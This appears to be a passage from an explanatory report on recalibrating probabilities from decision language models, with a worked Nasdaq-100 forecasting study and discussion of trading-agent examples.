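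Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same limit in *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*. They built a small model that follows a person's computer activity and estimates the probability that an assistant should offer help now. Its probabilities were too extreme, so they fitted a temperature of about 3.27, which turns 0.95 into 0.71. The Brier score improved from 0.310 to 0.259 and the expected calibration error from 0.336 to 0.227. The AUC stayed at 0.703, and no decisions changed at the cut-off of 0.5.

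The corrected forecasts were still poor, since a constant forecast of 34%, the share of test events that called for help, would have had a Brier score of 0.224. That share was 55% in the data used to fit the temperature and 88% in the training labels. The model gave about 81% of the test events a chance of 50% or more, and adjusting the temperature cannot bring any of those chances below 50%.

A temperature can also fail on new material. In *Narrow Decision Models*, Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) describe a small model for the decisions of a single organisation, such as which department should handle a court document. Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error from 0.188 to 0.033 on multiple-choice questions similar to those used for fitting. On yes/no questions, where the model was already well calibrated, the error rose from 0.012 to 0.030. The multiple-choice temperature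 made the forecasts worse on public datasets, in one case raising the log-loss from 0.123 to 0.232. Antunes and colleagues also warn against fitting a temperature to a sample in which every answer is right, because the best T is then close to zero and makes every forecast nearly certain. They set a lower limit on T to prevent this.

### Platt scaling

Platt scaling, which J. C. Platt published in 1999 for an older kind of classifier, adds a second number:

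logit(p′) = a × logit(p) + b

The slope a spreads the forecasts out or squeezes them together, and the offset b moves them all up or down. An ordinary logistic regression of the outcomes on the log-odds fits both numbers. For the 200 trades, a is 8.7 and b is 1.12, and the offset raises the forecasts for the better trades above 50%.

A slope that steep also magnifies noise. Near 47%, a change of one percentage point in the stated probability moves the corrected probability by almost nine points, so rounding to two decimals or a small variation between runs can change the decision. If the stated probabilities carry no information, the fitted slope will be close to zero and every corrected forecast will be close to the base rate.

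Zhuang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Ranking*, tested Platt scaling on Jev's estimates of whether a passage answers a search query. They fitted it to 2,257 query-passage pairs that human assessors had judged, then applied it to 2,786 pairs from a later year and a new collection of texts. Before correction, only 66% of the pairs to which Jev gave a probability above 0.9 were relevant.

| Jev on the later year | Before | After |
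|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.213 | 0.147 |
| Log-loss | 1.315 | 0.478 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.211 | 0.100 |
| AUC | 0.861 | 0.861 |

The same correction did less well on four collections from other fields. Log-loss still fell, but the average Brier score rose from 0.197 to 0.214.

Platt scaling also removed most of the effect of wording. Across eight versions of the question, Jev's Brier score ranged from 0.196 to 0.322. After a separate correction for each version, all eight scored between about 0.15 and 0.16. A user who rewrites the question therefore has to fit the correction again, but doesn't need to search for the wording with the best raw probabilities.

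Molas (2026) estimates in *Jev can't be calibrated* that a few hundred labelled examples can be enough to correct the probabilities. As with log-loss, forecasts of exactly 0 or 1 must first be moved slightly away from those values. Zhuang, Ma and colleagues move them by one in a million.

### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher stated probability should never go with a lower success rate. It has four steps:

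1. Sort the past cases by stated probability and work out the success rate at each value.
2. Where a value has a lower success rate than the value below it, merge the two groups and use their joint rate.
3. Repeat until the rates never fall.
4. Give each new forecast the rate of the group it belongs to.

For example, if four equal groups succeeded 20%, 50%, 40% and 70% of the time, isotonic regression merges the middle two into one group with a rate of 45%. The success rates of the 200 trades already rise at every step, so it leaves them unchanged.

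This method can repair errors that a straight line in log-odds cannot fit, such as forecasts that are accurate up to 60% and far too high above that. But it also fits chance variation in the data. With 50 trades in a group, the standard error of the success rate is up to 7 percentage points. A small group at either end may contain only failures or only successes, which makes the corrected forecast exactly 0 or 1. Merging also gives different forecasts the same value, and if a model ranks cases backwards, all its forecasts merge into the base rate.

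There is no data for isotonic regression to use outside the range of past forecasts. If a model has never given a probability above 50%, its record can't show how often a 60% forecast would come true. Platt scaling would still give a corrected probability (about 99%, with the numbers above), but it would be extrapolated entirely from lower forecasts.

### Prior shift

A prior shift requires only the forecasts and the base rate, which may come from historical records, so it can be applied without matching individual forecasts with outcomes.

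The formula follows from Bayes' rule. The odds of an event are p / (1 − p). The odds after seeing the evidence are the odds before it, multiplied by a factor for how much more common that evidence is among successes than among failures. Suppose a model weighs the evidence correctly but starts from a base rate of m when the real one is f. Its odds are then wrong by the same factor in every case, and the correction is

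p′ / (1 − p′) = p / (1 − p) × [f / (1 − f)] / [m / (1 − m)]

or, in log-odds,

logit(p′) = logit(p) + logit(f) − logit(m)

Users of a commercial model don't know m. If the forecasts are close together, their average is a good substitute for m. If they are widely spread, a program can search for the constant that makes the average of the corrected forecasts equal f.

Suppose forecasts average 0.48 for an event with a base rate of 0.365, which is close to the figures in the Nasdaq-100 test. The log-odds of 0.365 are −0.55 and those of 0.48 are −0.08, so the correction shifts each forecast's log-odds by −0.47. A forecast of 0.45 has log-odds of −0.20, which become −0.67, a probability of 0.34. A forecast of 0.54 has log-odds of 0.16, which become −0.31, a probability of 0.42, so it moves from above 50% to below.

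The shift corrects the overall level of the forecasts but doesn't improve discrimination, because it moves every forecast by the same amount in log-odds and so leaves their order and the AUC unchanged. If the event was no more common after a forecast of 0.54 than after one of 0.45, the remaining gap between the corrected forecasts of 0.42 and 0.34 is noise, and forecasting 0.365 every time would be better. For the 200 trades, by contrast, the average forecast was already nearly right, so a prior shift hardly changes the forecasts and leaves them squeezed.

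The base rate itself may be uncertain. If it comes from n independent outcomes, the standard error of the shift is about

1 / √(n × f × (1 − f))

When f is 0.365, the standard error of its log-odds is 0.21 with 100 outcomes and 0.44 with 22. The second figure is nearly as large as the shift, so it is better to estimate the base rate from a long price history than from a short test.

The correction goes wrong when the base rate changes. Suppose the market changes and the event now happens half the time. The shift should then be +0.08, and a stated 0.45 should become 0.47, but the old correction still turns it into 0.34. A user who notices the change can update f in the formula. Antunes and colleagues do this for the answer "none of these", which may be right more or less often in real use than in their calibration data. Updating f is enough only if nothing but the frequency has changed. If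 the same news now implies something different about the price, the user needs to collect new outcomes and refit the correction.

Molas argues that differences in base rates also prevent a developer from calibrating one general model for all its customers. Two companies may receive very different shares of spam, but Jev returns the same probability to both for the same message. Putting the base rate in the prompt may not fix this. Molas cites a user who got a 92% chance of heads from Jev for a fair coin.

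### Moving the threshold instead

A user who only wants better decisions can leave the probabilities alone and change the cut-off. For a single kind of decision, this can have exactly the same effect as Platt scaling. Acting when the corrected probability is above t is the same as acting when the stated probability is above the value c for which

logit(c) = (logit(t) − b) / a

For the 200 trades, a break-even probability of 52% corresponds to a stated probability just above 47%. Someone following the rule "trade above 47%" would accept the trades with a stated probability of 49%, as would someone using the corrected forecasts.

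Users often keep the default cut-off of 0.5. Husain and Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, give an extreme example in which a model scores every failure at 0.40 and everything else at 0.10. A cut-off of 0.30 separates the two groups perfectly, while 0.5 detects none of the failures. *Qwen-Audio-Jev* (2026), a technical report on a decision model for sound from Alibaba's Token Foundry, describes a similar real case. On a test of fake speech, the model had an AUC of 0.85, but at a cut-off of 0.5 it missed 64% of the positive cases and wrongly flagged under 4% of the rest. A different cut-off would have made both error rates about 23%.

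Husain and Saha compared six decision models on 100 records of conversations with an apartment-leasing agent, which humans had labelled for errors. The models were Jev, Perplexity's Decider, Liquid's d1 and d1-ultra, Cloudflare's Clef Flash and OpenAI's Decisions. For each model, they looked for the cut-off with the best F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged records that contain an error) with recall (the share of errors that the model flags). They also wanted precision and recall each to be at least 80%. Only Decider, d1-ultra and Decisions had a cut-off that met this minimum, and Decisions separated good records from bad ones best. These three gained less from tuning the cut-off than d1 and Clef Flash, which stayed below the minimum even after tuning.

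Husain and Saha recommend five-fold cross-validation to avoid choosing a cut-off that suits only one sample. A program divides the cases into five parts, chooses the cut-off on four, measures the result on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has served as the test. This reuses saved scores and needs no new calls to the model. With only 100 records, the measured precision and recall are still rough.

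Whether a cut-off still works after a change of model depends on which model changes. Liu and colleagues chose a cut-off for offering help using four language models that write the suggestions, then applied it to a fifth. The loss averaged only 0.4 points of F1 on a scale of 100. But the same model produced the probabilities throughout, so this isn't evidence that a cut-off tuned for Jev would suit Laya. Liu and colleagues also tried eight other ways of deciding when to help, and the best cut-off for each varied far more between language models.

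In *Beyond Ranking*, Zhuang, Ma and colleagues found that recalibration and threshold tuning worked about equally well for deciding how many search results to return for each query. Calculating the best number of results from Jev's corrected probabilities gave an average F1 of 0.638, while a threshold tuned on the earlier year gave 0.630. Always returning ten results gave 0.506.

For a fixed decision with fixed stakes, tuning the cut-off is enough. Recalibration is better when the stakes vary, because a tuned cut-off applies only to the payoffs used to choose it. If the gain on a trade is twice the loss, the break-even probability falls to 33%, and the cut-off for the stated probability falls to just under 45%. Someone with corrected probabilities can compare each one with that trade's break-even probability. The Kelly rule, which sets how much to stake, also needs a probability, because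 a cut-off only determines whether to trade.

### Training a model to give calibrated probabilities

Developers can also try to train a model to be calibrated. According to Roitman, TypeSafe has disclosed that Jev's training method, Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions (RLCD), uses proper scoring rules as its reward.

The exact reward is secret, but Antunes and colleagues explain the one used in an open reimplementation. The model assigns a probability pₐ to each option a and then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Let cₐ be 1 if option a is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward for picking a is its correctness minus its stated probability:

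rₐ = cₐ − pₐ

An answer given a probability of 60% earns 0.4 if it is right and −0.6 if it is wrong. The training algorithm, REINFORCE, changes the model's parameters in the direction rₐ∇log pₐ, where ∇ is the gradient, which points in the direction of fastest increase. A positive reward makes the chosen answer more probable, and a negative reward makes it less probable.

Because the model picks option a with probability pₐ, the average change is

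Σₐ pₐ (cₐ − pₐ) ∇log pₐ

The gradient of a logarithm is ∇log pₐ = ∇pₐ / pₐ, so the pₐ in front cancels:

Σₐ (cₐ − pₐ) ∇pₐ

The gradient of the squared error (pₐ − cₐ)² is 2(pₐ − cₐ)∇pₐ. The average change is therefore

−½ ∇ Σₐ (pₐ − cₐ)²

The sum is the Brier score added up over the options. Because of the minus sign, the reward on average moves the model in the direction that lowers, and so improves, this score, at half the strength of the full gradient. The identity depends on the algorithm treating each reward as a fixed number, even though the reward contains pₐ.

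Suppose a trade has a true 45% chance of profit. If the model states 60%, the average push is downwards, in proportion to the difference, 0.45 − 0.60. The average push is upwards if the model states 30%, and zero if it states 45%.

Rewarding correctness alone, by contrast, would drive the stated chance of profit towards zero. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average change is Σₐ cₐ∇pₐ. Over many such trades, "no profit" is right 55% of the time and "profit" 45%, so the average change always favours "no profit", whatever the model currently states. Training this way maximises the number of right answers, but the stated probability no longer distinguishes a 45% chance from a 5% one. Antunes and colleagues therefore expect models trained with this reward to be overconfident.

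A developer who knows the right answer for every training case can minimise the Brier score or log-loss directly, without reinforcement learning. Antunes and colleagues do this. The optimum is the same, and there is no noise from random picks. Reinforcement learning is useful when the developer sees only the result of the action taken, such as whether a document went to the right department. It also suits models that reason before they write a number. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a 14-billion-parameter language model that forecasts events and is trained with a reward equal to the negative of its squared error.

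The open replications have yet to show how much the RLCD reward contributes. *Chinese Decision* (2026) describes a family of models, nearly all trained with an RLCD term, but includes no otherwise identical models trained without it. *Qwen-Audio-Jev* sets out a reward whose expected value is the negative Brier score, but gives no results from before and after training with it. Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *StartLux-Decision*, used scoring rules to reward reasoning that improved a model's probabilities, with a penalty for excessive length. The reasoning became up to 65% shorter, while accuracy stayed about the same.

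Comparisons of direct training methods suggest that the choice of scoring rule makes little difference. Gan, Lee and Kang (*SanSi*, 2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on log-loss plus the Brier score and got a calibration error of 0.113. The same model had an error of 0.119 when they trained it on log-loss alone, the method used for Kev, an open counterpart to Jev. In *System One models Are Not Better Rerankers* (2026), a search model trained with an ordinary yes/no loss was as well calibrated as Clef Flash, a decision model of the same size. These results are unsurprising because log-loss is itself a proper scoring rule.

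### Passing uncertain cases on

A program can pass uncertain cases to a person or a stronger model instead of deciding them itself. The probabilities needn't be calibrated for this, as long as they rank the cases well. In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut and colleagues (2025) improved results on multiple-choice questions by withholding low-probability answers, using only a few labelled examples to set the cut-off.

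*StartLux-Decision* applies the idea within one model. The model first answers without reasoning, and if its top probability is at least 0.9, it keeps that answer. Otherwise it reasons in writing, produces a second set of probabilities, and combines the two sets, giving the second three quarters of the weight. On 7,800 questions that required some computation, the largest model answered 39% directly and was right on 96% of them. On the rest, accuracy rose from 57% to 93%. Reasoning corrected 1,783 errors and introduced 94.

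Choosing which cases to act on can spoil the calibration. Zhuang, Su and colleagues used one of their models to estimate the chance that answers to questions were right. Of the answers it rated at 80–90%, 92% were right. When they had it score 32 candidate answers and kept only the one with the highest score, accuracy in the same range fell to 78%, because picking the highest score favours answers the model has overrated. An investor who asks a model about 32 trades and makes only the most promising one faces the same problem, and should fit the correction to the outcomes of past top picks. When the researchers calibrated for the way the system selected its answers, the gaps between confidence and accuracy were at most 2.7 points in 184 settings.

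If a model's forecasts all lie between 42% and 50%, its confidence in either outcome never exceeds 58%. A rule that refers every case with confidence below 90% to a person would therefore refer all the trades. If the forecasts span too narrow a range but rank the trades well, recalibrating them before applying the rule would show which trades are close to the break-even probability.

Review is most valuable near that point. With equal stakes and no fees, a perfect reviewer would save an average of 50 cents per dollar risked on trades with a 50% chance of profit, but only 3 cents on trades with a 97% chance. If the 97% is wrong, the estimated saving is wrong too, so the program may skip the review that would reveal the mistake.

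In *Beyond Ranking*, Jev gave a probability of exactly 0 or 1 to 1,006 of the 2,786 pairs from the later year, and the human assessors disagreed with 158 of those. These 158 errors account for just over a quarter of Jev's total squared error, but a rule that sends only uncertain cases for review would never catch them. Recalibration can't single them out either, because it gives every forecast of 1 the same new value. To find such errors, the user also has to send a random sample of the confident cases for review.

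## Worked example: a decision model asked whether the Nasdaq-100 will fall

TypeSafe advertises that all of Jev's answers come with calibrated probabilities, a claim that Molas quotes and disputes. Zając and Dyrek, of AGH University of Krakow, tested the claim on the closing value of the Nasdaq-100 share index. They also calculated what an investor relying on the probabilities would have earned, which shows how errors in a forecast lead to errors in a portfolio.

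### The question and the four inputs

For each Friday in the test, the researchers asked whether the index would close lower four weeks later. Jev's number is therefore the chance of a decline, which would mean a loss for someone who owns the shares.

They asked the question with four different inputs:

1. The 50 most widely published English-language headlines of the week, half about the economy and markets and half about conflict and geopolitics.
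2. The same headlines, plus figures on conflict and the tone of the news in seven regions.
3. The regional figures alone.
4. Recent prices, described by returns over 1, 4, 13 and 52 weeks, volatility, and the distance from the past year's high.

The regional figures came from GDELT, a database that records news events around the world by place and type. The whole exercise took 373 queries and cost less than two cents.

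The researchers sent all these queries on 27 October 2026, when nearly all the outcomes were already known, so Jev might have remembered them from its training. TypeSafe hasn't published when the training data ends, so Zając and Dyrek measured it. They showed Jev pairs of statements about market events, one true and one false. Jev gave the true statements a probability 0.88 higher than the false ones for events in 2022, and 0.91 higher for March 2023. The gap fell to between 0.21 and 0.45 for August to November 2024, and to close to zero for January and April 2025.

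They therefore began the test in January 2025. The index's price history goes back to 1985, but only the most recent part could give Jev a fair test. Of the 95 Fridays up to 23 October 2026, the last four had no outcome yet, and the first three served only to start the running average that the prior shift needs. That left 88 weeks, or slightly fewer for the inputs affected by gaps in the news data.

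### Forecasts that hardly moved

When Jev was given headlines, its estimated chance of a decline stayed between 0.45 and 0.54 for the whole period, even in April 2025, when the United States announced new tariffs and the market crashed. Its estimated chance of no decline therefore stayed between 0.46 and 0.55, so both sometimes rose slightly above one half. The index closed lower after about 38% of the weeks.

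| Input | Average chance of a decline | Brier score | AUC | Average after prior shift | Brier score after prior shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | 48.0% | 0.247 | 0.46 | 36.4% | 0.236 |
| Headlines and regional figures | 47.5% | 0.246 | 0.45 | 36.5% | 0.235 |
| Regional figures | 45.3% | 0.240 | 0.56 | 36.7% | 0.235 |
| Prices | 46.6% | 0.243 | 0.52 | 36.4% | 0.234 |

Zając and Dyrek compared Jev with a forecast equal to the share of earlier weeks since 1990 that had preceded a decline. This forecast averaged 36.5% and had a Brier score of 0.235. Jev did not significantly beat it with any input, and headlines gave no more information than prices did.

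Nearly all of Jev's disadvantage came from its average forecast. Forecasting 48% every week would have given a Brier score of about 0.246, slightly better than Jev's 0.247 with headlines. The small weekly changes in Jev's forecasts didn't improve them.

The AUC values are consistent with chance, but each has a standard error of roughly 0.13 because there were only about 22 independent outcomes. Even the historical frequency, which hardly changed from week to week, had an AUC of 0.35. This test could have missed a modest ability to predict the direction.

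Zając and Dyrek recalculated the prior shift every week, which slightly changed the order of the forecasts as well as their average. The forecasts were so close together that their order meant little, and this slight change moved the AUC from 0.46 to 0.51 with headlines and from 0.56 to 0.49 with regional figures.

### From a ten-point error to an empty portfolio

Zając and Dyrek gave each set of forecasts to an imaginary investor, who divided money each week between QQQ, a fund that follows the Nasdaq-100, and US Treasury bills. The investor used half the Kelly stake, without borrowing or betting against the index:

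share in the fund = ½ × (expected return − return on Treasury bills) / variance

The investor held only bills if the result was negative and only the fund if it was above 1. The expected return combined the average past return in periods when the index fell with the average in periods when it didn't, weighted by the forecast.

Some invented round numbers show why ten points mattered so much. Suppose the index gains 5% on average in four-week periods when it doesn't fall and loses 5% on average when it does, while Treasury bills pay 0.3%. With a 48% chance of a decline, the expected return is 0.52 × 5% − 0.48 × 5% = 0.2%, which is less than the bills pay, so the investor avoids the fund. With a 36.5% chance, the expected return is 1.35%. If the standard deviation is 6.5%, the formula gives

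½ × (0.0135 − 0.003) / 0.065² = 1.24

and the investor puts everything in the fund. With these numbers, the share in the fund rises from zero to 100% as the chance of a decline falls from 47% to about 39%. Jev's average was on one side of that range and the historical frequency on the other.

The actual results followed this pattern.

| Forecast used | Average share in the fund | Annual return | Largest fall from a peak |
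|---|---|---|---|
| None (buy and hold) | 100% | 15.3% | 21.3% |
| Historical frequency | 100% | 15.3% | 21.3% |
| Jev with headlines | 1% | 3.1% | 0.8% |
| Jev with headlines, after prior shift | 98% | 14.5% | 21.4% |
| Jev with prices | 9% | 5.5% | 1.0% |
| Jev with prices, after prior shift | 98% | 16.3% | 19.1% |

With headlines, the uncorrected forecasts kept the investor out of a rising market and earned slightly less than Treasury bills alone. The prior shift raised the return from 3.1% to 14.5%, but the improvement came from the base rate. An investor who used only the historical frequency would have held the fund throughout and earned 15.3%. After the shift, Jev's forecasts changed only about 2% of the portfolio on average. Compared with buying and holding, those changes lost 0.8 percentage points a year with headlines and gained 1.0 with prices. Differences of that size over 88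 weeks could easily be luck.

The large gap in returns also depended on the market rising. If it had fallen steadily, the same uncorrected forecasts would have protected the investor and looked excellent despite their lack of skill.

A short trading record can be misleading. The study also tested a Markov-switching model, which assumes that the market alternates between calm and turbulent periods and estimates from past returns which kind is under way. From 1999 to 2026, its forecasts earned 12.2% a year, against 10.7% for buying and holding, and reduced the largest fall from 83% to 56%, though the advantage isn't statistically established. In Jev's test period, it earned only 1.0% a year because it sold after the April 2025 crash and missed the recovery. Over those weeks, it did worse than the uncorrected Jev.

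### Why fitting to outcomes failed

Zając and Dyrek also tried to correct Jev's forecasts with Platt scaling and isotonic regression. The corrected forecasts did worse than the historical frequency, with Brier scores of 0.246 to 0.280 from July 2025 onwards, compared with 0.234 to 0.239. A regression that combined Jev with the Markov model also did worse than the historical frequency, scoring 0.248 to 0.251.

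The likely reason is a lack of data. The first corrections used 26 past forecasts, which amount to six or seven independent outcomes. Even a method that had to learn only the overall frequency of declines would have a standard error of about 0.8 in log-odds with so few outcomes. If the true frequency were 37.5%, an estimate one standard error too low would be 21%, and an estimate one standard error too high would be 57%. Platt scaling must also estimate how steeply the chance of success changes with the forecast, which is hard because the forecasts barely differ.

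The prior shift avoided this problem by taking the frequency from 35 years of prices, and it was ready after four forecasts.

### Falls of more than 10%

Jev's error was much larger for a rarer event. In November 2026, the researchers gave Jev the headlines and prices again and asked whether the index would close more than 10% lower four weeks later.

| Forecast of a fall above 10% | Average forecast | Brier score | Average after prior shift | Brier score after prior shift |
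|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev with headlines | 24% | 0.071 | 4.7% | 0.023 |
| Jev with prices | 16% | 0.042 | 4.2% | 0.023 |
| Historical frequency | about 4% | 0.023 | – | – |

The two sets of answers also fit together badly. Jev's headline forecasts give a 48% chance of a decline and a 24% chance of a fall of more than 10%, which implies that half of all declines are that large. In the index's history, about one in nine declines is.

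The large-fall forecasts only partly support Zając and Dyrek's suggestion that Jev starts too close to 50% because it learned from balanced questions. Jev gave a large fall a lower probability than any decline, but that probability was still far too high. The correction needed with headlines was about −2.0 in log-odds for a large fall, compared with about −0.5 for any decline. An investor who measured the correction on one question and applied it to the other would still have had a large error.

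The wording is another possible explanation. Li, He and Li found that Jev leans towards "yes" when it is uncertain, so its probabilities for a statement and its opposite add up to about 1.13. If this bias inflated both answers equally here, it would account for six or seven of the ten points. Zając and Dyrek used only one wording, with "closes lower" as the true answer. Asking whether the index would close at the same level or higher would help distinguish the explanations. The answer should be about 52% if Jev starts too close to 50%, and about 65% if the "yes" bias is responsible. At the study's prices, repeating the question for all 88 weeks would cost less than half a cent.

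The Markov model couldn't predict ordinary declines, with an AUC of 0.50 over 1,771 weeks, but it did better on falls of more than 10%, with an AUC of 0.81. Turbulent periods tend to last for months, and large falls are more common during them. A model whose forecasts of direction stay near the base rate may therefore still be useful for a different question about the same market. The test can't show whether this is true of Jev, because only two of its test weeks preceded such a fall, both in the sell-off of early 2025.

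### What 88 weeks can establish

In the test period alone, the ten-point gap between Jev's average forecast and the observed frequency is about one standard error, so it could be luck. The small calibration error after the prior shift, 0.015, was also lucky, because even with exactly the right base rate, the average forecast would typically miss the frequency in 22 independent outcomes by about eight points.

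The long history is much stronger evidence. In 36.7% of 2,142 weeks, the index closed lower four weeks later. Because the four-week periods overlap, these weeks amount to about 535 independent outcomes, which gives a standard error of about two points. An average forecast of 48% is more than five standard errors above the historical rate.

This argument works only if 2025 and 2026 were not unusually risky years. If they were, a forecast of more declines than usual might have been reasonable. But Jev's forecasts were almost the same in calm weeks and during a crash, and whether it was given headlines or prices. This suggests a default answer near one half more than an assessment of the risk in those years.

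The large-fall question gives further evidence that the probabilities were too high. If the chance of such a fall had averaged 24%, about five of 22 independent periods should have contained one. There was only one such episode, and the chance of one or none would have been about 2%. The evidence against the forecasts made from prices is weaker, because a true chance of 16% would produce one episode or none about 11% of the time.

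Base rates can also change, as another study of market forecasts shows. In *Honest Small Decision Models for Finance*, Kumar (2026) trained decision models with 0.8 to 32 billion parameters on questions about 40 large US companies, using actual share returns as the answers. The models were given technical indicators such as recent returns and trading volume. They were right between 50.1% and 52.1% of the time when asked whether a share would be higher after a given number of trading days. Always answering "yes" would have been right 51.9% of the time.

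These models had no detectable ability to predict direction, but many of their forecasts were honest about it. One model with two billion parameters gave an average chance of a rise that closely matched the actual frequency in 2025:

| Trading days ahead | Average forecast of a rise | Actual frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.3% | 52.0% |
| 5 | 53.5% | 53.4% |
| 10 | 54.6% | 53.9% |

The untrained models had been badly miscalibrated on the same kind of question. Training on real outcomes taught them roughly how often shares rise, information that Jev's Nasdaq forecasts lacked.

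But over 21 days, shares rose 55.5% of the time in the training years and only 48.2% in 2025. A model with nine billion parameters gave an average forecast of 67.0%, which was far too optimistic. A prior shift based on the training years would still have left the average forecast about seven points too high. Kumar recommends updating the base rate as new outcomes arrive. This would help with gradual changes, but a short window brings back the problem of too few outcomes.

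### News that the market already knows

Jev's headlines may have been no help because share prices had already reacted to them. A larger experiment by Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026), *Track or Follow?*, supports this explanation. They built a trading system that chose each week among 100 heavily traded US companies. A model read each news item and gave probabilities for questions such as whether the news helped or harmed the company's prospects. Ordinary software then combined these answers with prices and company accounts to set the positions.

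The system used the same question format as Jev, but the main tests used GPT-4.1-mini and took its judgments from its token probabilities. These judgments reflected how the market received the news. Across 27,556 items, their rank correlation with the company's share return on the day of the event and the next day was 0.119, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relationship. When the return was measured from the first trade after the article appeared, the correlation fell to 0.023.

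Much of the news had come out too late. Of the articles about earnings that the company had also reported to the US regulator, 72% appeared after the official filing, typically about half an hour later. Some articles only described how the price had already moved. A model can correctly judge that such news is good for a company and still be unable to predict what the price will do next.

The judgments added no useful information to the weekly ranking of shares. Adding them to the system lowered its rank correlation with the following week's returns by 0.016 (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.029), so any effect they had was slightly harmful. The software may have missed some useful information, though, since it had recovered only 37% of an artificial signal that the researchers planted before the test.

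Feng and colleagues also gave Jev 549 news items published after its release. The correlation between its judgments and the initial market reaction was 0.102, similar to GPT-4.1-mini's in the main test, but the sample covered only three weeks. They didn't test whether Jev's judgments improved the weekly portfolio.

### The Jev Trader run

Jev's stated confidence in trading isn't always near one half. In September 2026, a developer called Moon published a video of Jev Trader, a program built overnight that used Jev to trade the cryptocurrency MON with simulated money. It made a new decision for every block, the batch in which a blockchain records transactions, and usually responded in 70 to 170 milliseconds. *号称"逆天"的Jev模型*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, describes the ten-second recording, which covers about 30 blocks.

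The program switched repeatedly between buying and selling. One sequence was buy at 87% confidence, sell at 91%, buy at 85%, sell at 91% and buy at 76%. Moon reported a simulated loss of $31,680.

The video doesn't show that Jev was wildly overconfident, because the article doesn't specify what event the confidence referred to. "Sell, 91%" might mean a 91% chance that the price would be lower one block later, or a strong preference for selling among the available options. The number may also have been Jev's rescaled confidence score. *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) quotes the formula for that score from the documentation. With two options, a score of 0.91 would correspond to a probability of about 95% for the preferred one.

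Frequent reversals don't prove miscalibration either. If the price bounced up and down from block to block, a model could be right to predict a rise and then a fall a moment later. It could also be right nine times out of ten and still lose money if the fees on each trade exceeded the price movements.

The loss is poor evidence about the decisions in the video, because almost all of it came before the recording started. The position was down 5.19% at the start of the recording and 5.28% at the end. The article gives the position as 600 MON, which would have been worth about $13 at the prices shown. A 5.28% loss equals $31,680 only if the position was worth $600,000.

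The video therefore can't test calibration, because that requires a defined event and a record of outcomes. Even if the video had both, 30 consecutive blocks would mostly reflect a single market movement. The run attracted attention partly because it lost money, so it isn't a fair sample of what such programs do.

There is better evidence that Jev can be overconfident when it chooses between options. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested it on problems with known probabilities. In one set of 100, Jev always picked the likeliest outcome, but the probability it gave that outcome was off by an average of 54 percentage points, and was usually too high. But on the Nasdaq question, it gave too low a probability to the likelier outcome, no decline. So a user who finds Jev too cautious on one question can't assume it will be too cautious on the next.

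### Caution without a probability

There seems to be no prominent first-hand report of a trading test in which a model's estimated chance of profit stayed below one half throughout. Accounts of cautious trading agents are easier to find, but caution can take forms unrelated to the chance of profit.

The Los Angeles Times' *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* (2026) describes one such agent. Jake Nesler, a software engineer in Pennsylvania, spent two and a half weeks teaching Claude how he thought about risk and when to buy, then gave it a simulated $100,000 account. The agent kept choosing shares in large, established companies, which he found too safe, so he repeatedly pushed it towards riskier trades. It had a series of losses in its first week. After further adjustments, it gained about 7% in 30 days, while the S&P 500 index of large US companies gained about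 4.5%.

The newspaper attributes the agent's caution to the conventional financial advice in its training data. That is plausible, but the article includes no probabilities to check it against, and the agent may have avoided riskier trades even when it expected them to make money.
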